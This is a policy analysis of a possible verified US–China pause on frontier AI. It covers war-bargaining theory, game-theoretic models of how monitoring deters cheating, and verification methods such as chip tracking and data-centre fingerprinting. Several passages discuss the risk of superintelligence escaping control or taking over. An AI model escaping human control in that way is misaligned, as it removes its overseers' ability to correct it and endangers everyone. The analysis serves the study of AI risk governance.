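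People who believe China is racing point to what its companies say and spend. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the plan as a reason a US-only moratorium would help China. Chinese developers also go to considerable trouble to rent, import and smuggle chips, and their best models are only months behind American ones.

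The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Wu's plan shows that a large company wants superintelligence, or wants investors to think it does, but not that the Communist Party has made superintelligence a national goal. Still, companies are also running the race in the US, so the absence of a secret Chinese state project does not prove that China is holding back.

The fact that Chinese companies publish their strongest models is better evidence against a state-led sprint, because a government hoping to win a decisive lead would be unlikely to let its companies give the results away. But it is weak evidence about the future, since a follower loses less by publishing than a leader does, and Beijing could stop the releases if its companies moved ahead. So far, the evidence supports the view that China is making a determined effort to keep up in AI, but does not establish that it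 is in a national race for superintelligence.

An agreement depends as much on what each government believes as on what is true. In the second table, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. In his essay, Triolo calls the race story self-fulfilling and warns that it could lead to something worse than a race. A government that thought its rival was close to AGI might consider attacking the rival's data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made.

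### The commitment problem

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could fail even if they understood each other's motives perfectly. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. Rational states still sometimes fight, and one reason is that they hide their strength or resolve to get better terms. Another is that no higher authority can hold a state to a bargain once it is strong enough to break it, which is known as the commitment problem.

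Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Rivals who meet repeatedly can often deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate. If the two countries repeated the contest in the first table above, with only a temporary lead at stake each time, restraint could last as long as each gave the next round at least 65% as much weight as the present one. But if the winner of an AI race could disarm the loser for good, the threat of retaliation would fail, because the loser, like a gunslinger shot in the back, couldn't carry it out.

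He also shows that the danger of surprise attack prevents peace from holding on its own when striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stake. If a state wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, the advantage is 30 percentage points, so peace won't hold on its own if the combined costs are less than 30% of the stake.

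Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind surprise attacks, preventive wars and disputes over assets that bring power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. The declining state would accept a fair share of future benefits. Its rival can promise that share today, but will have no reason to keep that promise after becoming strong.

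Suppose two states are dividing a stake worth 100 today and 1,000 later. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes the whole stake in both periods. A state with an even chance of winning expects 540 from fighting now, which is half of 1,100, minus the cost of 10. If it waits, it can get at most 100 today, and later its rival will leave it only what it could win by fighting then.

| Chance of winning later | War cost to each side | Fighting now yields | Waiting yields at most |
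|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | 540 | 540 |
| 10% | 10 | 540 | 190 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 100 |

The state has nothing to gain from war if waiting lowers its chance of winning to 45%. If waiting lowers it to 10%, the state attacks, because even getting the whole of today's stake would not make up for what it will lose. In the last row, the shift in power is just as large, but the state waits because war is so destructive.

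Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what peace saves. Let R₀ and R₁ be what the rising state would get by fighting today and later, D₀ what the declining state would get by fighting today, S the whole stake, and δ the weight that the states give to the future. Bargaining must break down if:

δR₁ − R₀ > S − (R₀ + D₀)

The left side is the growth in what the rising state can take by force, and the right side is what a war today would destroy. With δ at 1, the left side is zero in the first row of the table, where war would destroy 20. In the second row, the left side is 350 and war would still destroy only 20, so the states fight. In the third row, the left side is again 350, but war would destroy 1,000, so a peaceful bargain exists.

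Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state that must spend indefinitely to deter its rival may decide that a single war would cost less. A long AI race could create the same temptation if each country had to spend ever more on data centres just to stay safe.

### Slow takeoff, fast takeoff and nuclear deterrence

A slow takeoff is like repeating the first row of the example. Suppose that the follower's chance falls from 50% to 10% in eight steps of five points, and that each step offers the same stakes as before. The follower never does better by fighting, because the leader can compensate it at each step from the stakes available then. The follower may end up just as weak as in a fast takeoff, but it will have received something at every step for not fighting.

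In a fast takeoff, the follower's relative power falls all at once, and most of the value comes afterward, when the leader's promises are least believable. If the steepest part lasts only about three months, as in Gan's model, the follower would have to decide what to do before it began, based on forecasts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and describes a significant risk of war in the period before one state reaches superintelligence.

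Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But these doubts would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself week by week, and Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The disbelief that now makes a preventive attack unlikely also makes an early agreement unlikely, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence would see little reason to accept limits on it.

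Both small and large leads create risks. Katzke and Futerman point out that a follower may not attack if it thinks it can still win, which requires a close contest. But the race models predict the most corner-cutting when the contest is close. A large lead reduces the pressure to cut corners but gives the follower more reason to attack. A verified limit could avoid both problems by holding the two countries at similar levels, so that power does not shift at all. The commitment problem would return if either country cheated or when the limit ended.

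Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that speed could help. She thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. That would reduce wars caused by hidden information, but it would not solve the commitment problem, in which the follower attacks because it correctly foresees the shift in power. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects that fast competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

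Nuclear weapons are the reason to hope that the last row of the example is the realistic one. They make war ruinous for both sides now, and they limit what a leader could later take by force. If the leader would still suffer losses of 500 in a war after the takeoff, fighting would net it only 400, and it would do better to concede anything up to 600. Including today's stake, the follower could then hope for as much as 700. If AI shielded the leader so well that its losses would be only 10, fighting would net it 890, and it would concede at most 110. The follower would then get no more than 210 by waiting. If it attacked today and suffered losses of 300, it would still net 250, so it would attack.

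Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a large arsenal on the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. The argument is strong when applied to AGI and the early stages of a takeoff. It is harder to judge for superintelligence, because nobody can list the methods it might find.

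Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that a leader who fears a disarming strike may attack to prevent one even if it is impossible. Nuclear deterrence also works best against all-out war. A follower that expected a cyberattack or a limited strike to stay limited might put the damage far below 500, so it could be tempted to sabotage AI projects even if it would never consider an invasion. Both governments therefore have reason to protect the other's deterrent, and to show that they are doing so before a takeoff begins.

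### Does fear of losing control change the problem?

Past rivals also shared an interest in avoiding disaster, since neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a nuclear war. That shared interest could be stronger with AI. A nuclear weapon in storage mainly threatens the other side, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control threatens its builder as soon as it exists. Winning the race would not protect the winner, so even a government that cared only about its own survival would have a reason to stop. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a danger that earlier arms races lacked. If both governments believed in the danger strongly enough, they would be in the situation shown in the second table, or a better one, and a limit would need much less trust.

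But both sides have to hold the belief strongly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be dead than Red. A leading country that thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's may even see the danger as a reason to finish first.

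A shared fear may also fade just when the follower needs it. Suppose that researchers in the leading country found a reliable way to control superintelligence and cut the risk of racing alone from 50% to 10%. The leader's payoff from racing alone would rise from 50 to 90, and restraint would no longer be its best choice. The world would be safer from a loss of control, but the leader's fear would no longer protect the follower, perhaps just as the gap between them began to widen.

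The countries still have reason to share safety research, because if only one knows how to control AGI, the other may still build a system it cannot control. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. They also mention that AGI might help governments make binding commitments, which would directly address the commitment problem. But nobody has shown how this would work between two nuclear powers, and the country that was behind would have to trust the enforcement mechanism before the leader became strong enough to disable it. The two governments have a better chance of agreeing on limits while both still fear losing control and neither expects to win.

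## How much time an agreement leaves to answer cheating

Governments that agreed on a limit would still have to worry about cheating. Gan's model of a US–China pause estimates how long a country would have to discover a secret programme and restart its own research, what it would cost to use that time, and how the time changes as the pause goes on.

In the model, the pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and both countries plan to maintain it for 36 months. They stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead.

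### Why a six-month lead can give twelve months' room

The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for instance by distilling the leader's models or using its algorithms. Gan calls learning from the leader "diffusion". If G is the gap in capability between the countries, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower's total speed is a + δG.

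Now suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

After t months, its size is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero. That happens after the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. The lead itself is shorter than T*, because it is the time the follower would need if it kept up its initial speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives:

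T* / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 2 when u is about 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first. Suppose the gap is 100 points. In the first month the follower gains 16.7 points, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But it has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so it slows down. After six months it is still 31 points behind, and by the end it gains only 3.4 points a month. Catching up therefore takes 12 months.

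The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as models improve, puts the share at 81%, but nobody has measured it directly.

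Six months is a reasonable figure for the American lead in public models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on benchmark scores in October. But a difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and Chinese developers had only three of the top 15 models in that ranking.

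The catch-up time also limits how long the leader could pause alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. In the model, the answer depends on both the size of the lead and the source of the follower's progress. A leader that kept about 0.9% of its compute on capability research would never fall behind Gan's follower, but its lead could shrink until it had almost no time to react to a surprise.

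### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether two governments would choose to keep a pause. Each puts a value of 1 on surviving and 4 on controlling advanced AI, and they would share control equally if both paused or both raced. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
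|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises alone would not hold. Monitoring can change the choice if it finds cheating in time. Let w be the response window in months and m the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of a finding within the window is:

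1 − e^(−mw)

A country that finds a secret programme restarts its own research, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 too, instead of 3.2.

For monitoring to deter, cheating must not pay better than complying:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, monitoring must produce at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month. That is a low standard, since a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it, with only a 32% chance of being found within the window. A 32% chance is enough because a cheater loses 1.5 if the other country catches it in time and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

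Monitoring must also leave both countries better off pausing than racing. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, but monitoring reduces that advantage by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month.

Both conditions hold as long as the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the burden of monitoring enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause.

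### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

In the model, each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause in research, and is used to serve customers or do safety research. The speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so the potential speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but has more chips to close it with.

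| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0 each, than accept the burden of monitoring. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

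In the previous section, the commitment problem came from a shift in the two countries' relative capabilities that both could foresee. Here the capability gap stays the same, but the speed at which either country could advance its AI after breaking the deal increases. A government that watched only its rival's best model would miss this. The AI Futures Project describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement ended.

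An inspection deadline can therefore become too long even if nobody has broken the agreement. Suppose a 24-month pause requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year. That is soon enough if the cheating starts on the first day. But if the follower starts cheating at month 12, it catches up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who find its programme after ten months have met their deadline but are too late. Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter as the pause goes on, or an earlier restart.

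Compute may be growing more slowly than the model assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued, installed compute would eventually grow at about the same rate, and the window would shrink more slowly. But Gan finds that if compute doubled every three months, cooperation would be sustainable only until month 10.9.

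If the two countries also stopped installing chips, the window would no longer shrink for this reason. But the model assumes that capability is frozen, and a more efficient training method that one country developed during the pause and kept to itself would shorten the window just as extra chips do. The countries would therefore still have to restrict research, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats as a separate pillar of an agreement because chip controls leave a gap.

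### Terms that buy more time

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost cuts the critical window to 3.4 months and makes cooperation sustainable until month 31.8. A breakout started then could not succeed before the 36-month pause ended and research restarted on schedule. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, so the pause could not begin.

Slow decisions shorten the pause that the two governments can sustain. If the leader needs one month to restart its research after a finding of cheating, the last sustainable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. Two governments that wanted a longer pause could therefore gain several months by deciding in advance who may order a restart and on what evidence.

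The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a full 36-month pause by about a third. If the risk that governments see in joint restraint falls by the same proportion, from 10% to 6.8%, the pause becomes worth 2.6 to each country. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months and cooperation is sustainable until month 25.5. Checking the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer if the increase were less than 27%.

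The leader can lengthen the window on its own, through export controls and better protection of its models. Halving diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. But the follower also has to want the agreement. If the leader expected 55% of the control over AI after an open race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. Cooperation would then end at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader expected 60%.

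### When the rivals are more alike

The follower in the main example depends heavily on the leader. Gan also looks at followers with the same six-month lag that do more of their own research.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month at which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
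| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | never |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 | never |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause with this follower could begin, because 4.4 months is longer than the 3.4 months required.

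China is probably closer to the second row than to the first. The follower in the first row does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has about a sixteenth of America's training compute, which would give it a quarter of the leader's research speed by the model's square-root rule. A pause would then be sustainable for about eight months instead of 19. The gap between individual companies can be smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Chinese and open-model developers with a tenth of their competitors' compute, which would give them almost a third of the research speed.

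American policy may be pushing China back the other way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation could increase the Chinese lag to nine months. Gan gives a formula for the extreme case, in which diffusion stops completely:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

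T is the catch-up time, L the follower's lag in months, d the month of the pause in which it starts to cheat, and κ its research capacity relative to the leader's. Both countries' capacity grows at the rate γ, 0.058 a month. A follower nine months behind with a quarter of the leader's capacity would need almost 17 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, and cooperation would be sustainable until about month 21. If the follower's weaker position also meant that the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race, cooperation would be sustainable only until about month 15. Cutting off diffusion could therefore make an agreement last longer, though by less than the wider lead alone suggests.

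If two countries have equal capability, a cheater has no gap to close and moves ahead immediately. Whether a pause can last then depends on how far ahead the cheater must get to gain a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, a pause is never sustainable at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes nine months, cooperation can last until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

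In the main example, the follower also has a fixed 12 months to answer cheating by the leader, even though the leader's compute grows too. If a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive after the same 12 months of progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation again ends at month 12.4.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the dates are sensitive to them. If control of advanced AI were worth 8 instead of 4, a successful breakout would be worth 6.4 and joint restraint 4.3. The critical window would lengthen to 8.9 months, and cooperation would end around month 11. A government convinced that the winner of the race would win everything would value control even more highly.

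A high risk of AI takeover can make the threat to restart less believable. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to wait than to join a race that would probably destroy both, and the rival would know it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then sustainable until month 10.4. If the chance is 25% instead, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the governments stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

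In the model, deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than protecting against it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. If both governments paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, its chance on the first day would still be 51%. Reducing that to 5% would take 0.25 findings a month, about four and a half times what they would pay for. A government that thinks its rival might gamble, misjudge the odds or lose control of its laboratories would want far better monitoring than the model's minimum.

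Racing remains an equilibrium even when both conditions hold, because a government that expects the other to cheat does better by racing, with or without inspectors. The model can show how long cooperation could last, but it does not predict that two governments would choose it.

The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that makes a deal verifiable can also threaten a country's security. Suppose that letting in inspectors exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, a third of what it gains from the pause. The countries could then sustain only enough monitoring for 0.037 findings a month, the critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end before month six. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, the pause could not begin.

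Other assumptions may overstate the danger from the follower. In the model, a breakout counts as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps for a cyberattack.

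The benefit of a pause is also uncertain. In the simulations, a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe to 7%, compared with 80% in a race. That result assumes the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the chance is 79% even with the pause.

### Slower takeoffs and a takeoff of weeks

Lengthening the full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes when cooperation ends, moving it from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Gan keeps the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time the same, and the window shrinks as compute grows, however long the takeoff lasts. But with the longer takeoff, a 36-month pause leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, mostly from the follower, which does less safety research. Having the follower match the leader's safety research therefore helps more, and can keep cooperation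 sustainable until month 31.7, near the end of the pause.

The speed of takeoff matters more for a later pause than for the one in the model, which begins where progress is slowest. Plan A would pause much later, once AI matches top human experts. If research kept accelerating as it does in the model, AI would by then gain as much capability in 18 days as in the first 12 months of the takeoff. A follower six months behind would still need months to catch up, because it would have to get through the steepest part of the takeoff by itself. But a leader that cheated could pull decisively ahead in less than three weeks, and the follower would have only that long to notice and respond.

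With a window of 18 days and the baseline costs, none of the model's conditions would hold. Deterring the leader would take about 0.64 findings a month, more than 11 times what either country would pay for, so the cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than 90%. If the follower took a month to restart, the window would close first. Even an immediate restart might not be enough, because the follower's research would be slower at first and the gap would already be growing every day.

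The two countries would have much more time to respond to cheating if they paused before AI did most of the research. The AI Futures Project recommends slowing down sharply at about the point where Gan's pause begins. Its members' median forecasts put that point between 2027 and 2030. The project also warns that by the time people agree AI has reached that point, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

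## How compliance could be checked, and what faster progress does to the checks

Gan's model shows how often inspectors must find secret programmes for a pause to hold, but not how they would find them. The obvious way is for governments to open their sites to inspectors. This can prove that a government is keeping its promise, but what the inspectors see may also help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must make cheating likely to be detected without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage, and for some weapons no amount of access does both.

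Their model also shows when a state can do without inspectors. One country promises not to arm, and the other watches it with spies and satellites. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ the chance that the watcher detects a round that has not succeeded, and k the cost of trying. S is what the agreement is worth to the two countries together, and T is what a successful cheater would gain compared with having no agreement. If future gains count as much as present ones, the agreement can hold only if:

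[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λT − k

Suppose S is 100, T is 500 and k is 5. If a round of cheating has a 10% chance of success, the watcher needs a 39% chance of detecting it. If faster technical progress raises the chance of success to 20%, the watcher needs a 94% chance of detecting it. Spies and satellites might be enough to reach 39%, but reaching 94% would probably require the other country to admit inspectors.

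Iraq shows how inspections can fail to settle whether a state has complied. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never convinced the outside world that the programmes were over, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

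States that agreed to limit weapons mostly chose ones they could count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could track, and most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself. A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but a limit on training applies to what the chips inside compute, which nobody can see from outside.

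### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

The most valuable thing in an AI data centre is the information on its computers, which includes the models' weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model), the training code and data, and customers' messages. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working paper, June 2026) plans for the worst case, in which the inspecting government and all its companies work together to steal these secrets. Inspectors would also see the site's layout, power supply and security, and this knowledge would help anyone planning to sabotage it.

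Some of these secrets leak far more easily than others. If engineers could limit any hidden signal from the monitoring equipment to 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. A one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute. Such limits protect models well but do little to protect the ideas a follower needs to catch up without more chips.

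Rules on military use would be harder to check than limits on training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Checking the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, for example, would require each country to let the other examine the software in its drones and command posts, and either could change that software after the inspectors left.

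### Counting chips and inspecting sites

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether a developer produced its declared models as it claims, whether those models pass the agreed tests, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether the country has undeclared data centres.

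*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a developer can spread one training run over many smaller sites, but only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory, count those already installed, and use cameras to check that none leave a declared site. Governments could start this at once if they granted each other access.

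The checks are weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Sales records show the first buyer, but some of China's chips arrived through smugglers, and Chinese developers rent others in foreign data centres. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for site visits. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method would probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

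Satellite images provide an independent check on declared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the images, including at Memphis, Tennessee. Images can show that a site exists and how fast it is growing, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing.

Rapid AI progress would affect counts of new chips less than most other checks, because factories and power stations take years to build. But it would make the first inventory of existing chips more urgent, because a takeoff lasting months would run mostly on chips installed before it began.

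### Checking what the chips compute

Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do. But neither country fully trusts chips that the other designed or made, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might need replacing. Replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

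The alternative is to add separate monitoring devices to existing chips. Network taps copy the data passing between machines, and sensors measure quantities such as power use. These measurements help show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

Cankaya describes a system in which taps record a data centre's work. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspector only a cryptographic fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change. The inspector then picks records at random, and the owner feeds them into a sealed room, where computers repeat the work and release only the kind of answer both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work complied with the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies fingerprints to all data that enters or leaves a data centre, and adds a gateway that removes signals hidden in the timing of messages.

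Random checks can catch a large violation even when they are sparse. If a forbidden training run consisted of a million pieces of work and inspectors checked one in every 200,000, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing the run entirely. Cankaya adds that a government that wants to cheat in secret is easier to deter than an open attacker, because one failure exposes it.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. A fingerprint may fail to match because of a software fault or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If inspectors made two million checks a day and one in a million went wrong by accident, they would have about 730 false alarms a year. Treating each as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheater blame violations on accidental errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure in which the owner discloses more and more until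 the cause is clear. If a breakout could become decisive in weeks, as it could late in Gan's takeoff, that procedure would have to finish within days.

Little of this equipment is ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought that, without substantial progress, a state could probably evade both kinds of technical monitoring. An engineering firm is now building a pilot that repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people to plan the field's work.

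Cankaya thinks a system built from existing parts should take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are design goals, since nobody has yet built the full system. If development took another one to two years and governments waited for a takeoff like Gan's before starting, the equipment would arrive near the end of the takeoff or later. More capable AI would also help attackers look for flaws in the monitoring devices, giving the country with the best AI an advantage.

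### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can start monitoring compute without an agreement, and the Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop their own means of doing so. Many past agreements relied on intelligence because it exposes no secrets to foreign inspectors. But a government that accuses its rival based on a secret source may have to either expose the source or ask other countries to take its word. Baker and colleagues also consider it unclear how well intelligence would work against a determined state.

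Whistleblower programmes are closer to ready than any of the monitoring devices because they need no new technology. A treaty could let staff report violations confidentially to an international body, and could protect and reward those who do. Protecting them would be hard if the government itself were cheating. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Baker and colleagues say that both methods depend on how many people are involved and how loyal or how good at lying they are.

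Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 200 insiders then has an 87% chance of being exposed within the year, and one with 20 has an 18% chance. If AI agents did more of the research, a secret project could employ fewer people, so this check would weaken as a takeoff went on. In principle, the agents could do part of the whistleblowers' job. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A cheating government would also try to train that refusal out of its own models.

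### Two plans for a verified limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

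| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe | Advance under control, pause at the level of top human experts, then restart |
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Chips | At most the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites | New and existing chips go to sites that the other side can audit |
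| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Companies publish their methods, and regulators slow improvements |
| Control | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Joint US–China control, with other countries as near-voteless observers |

MIRI's thresholds are low enough that the draft would forbid training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in total, would reach the monitored threshold in two weeks and the forbidden one in four years. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would have continuous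 physical access to the chips until engineers developed controls that needed fewer visits.

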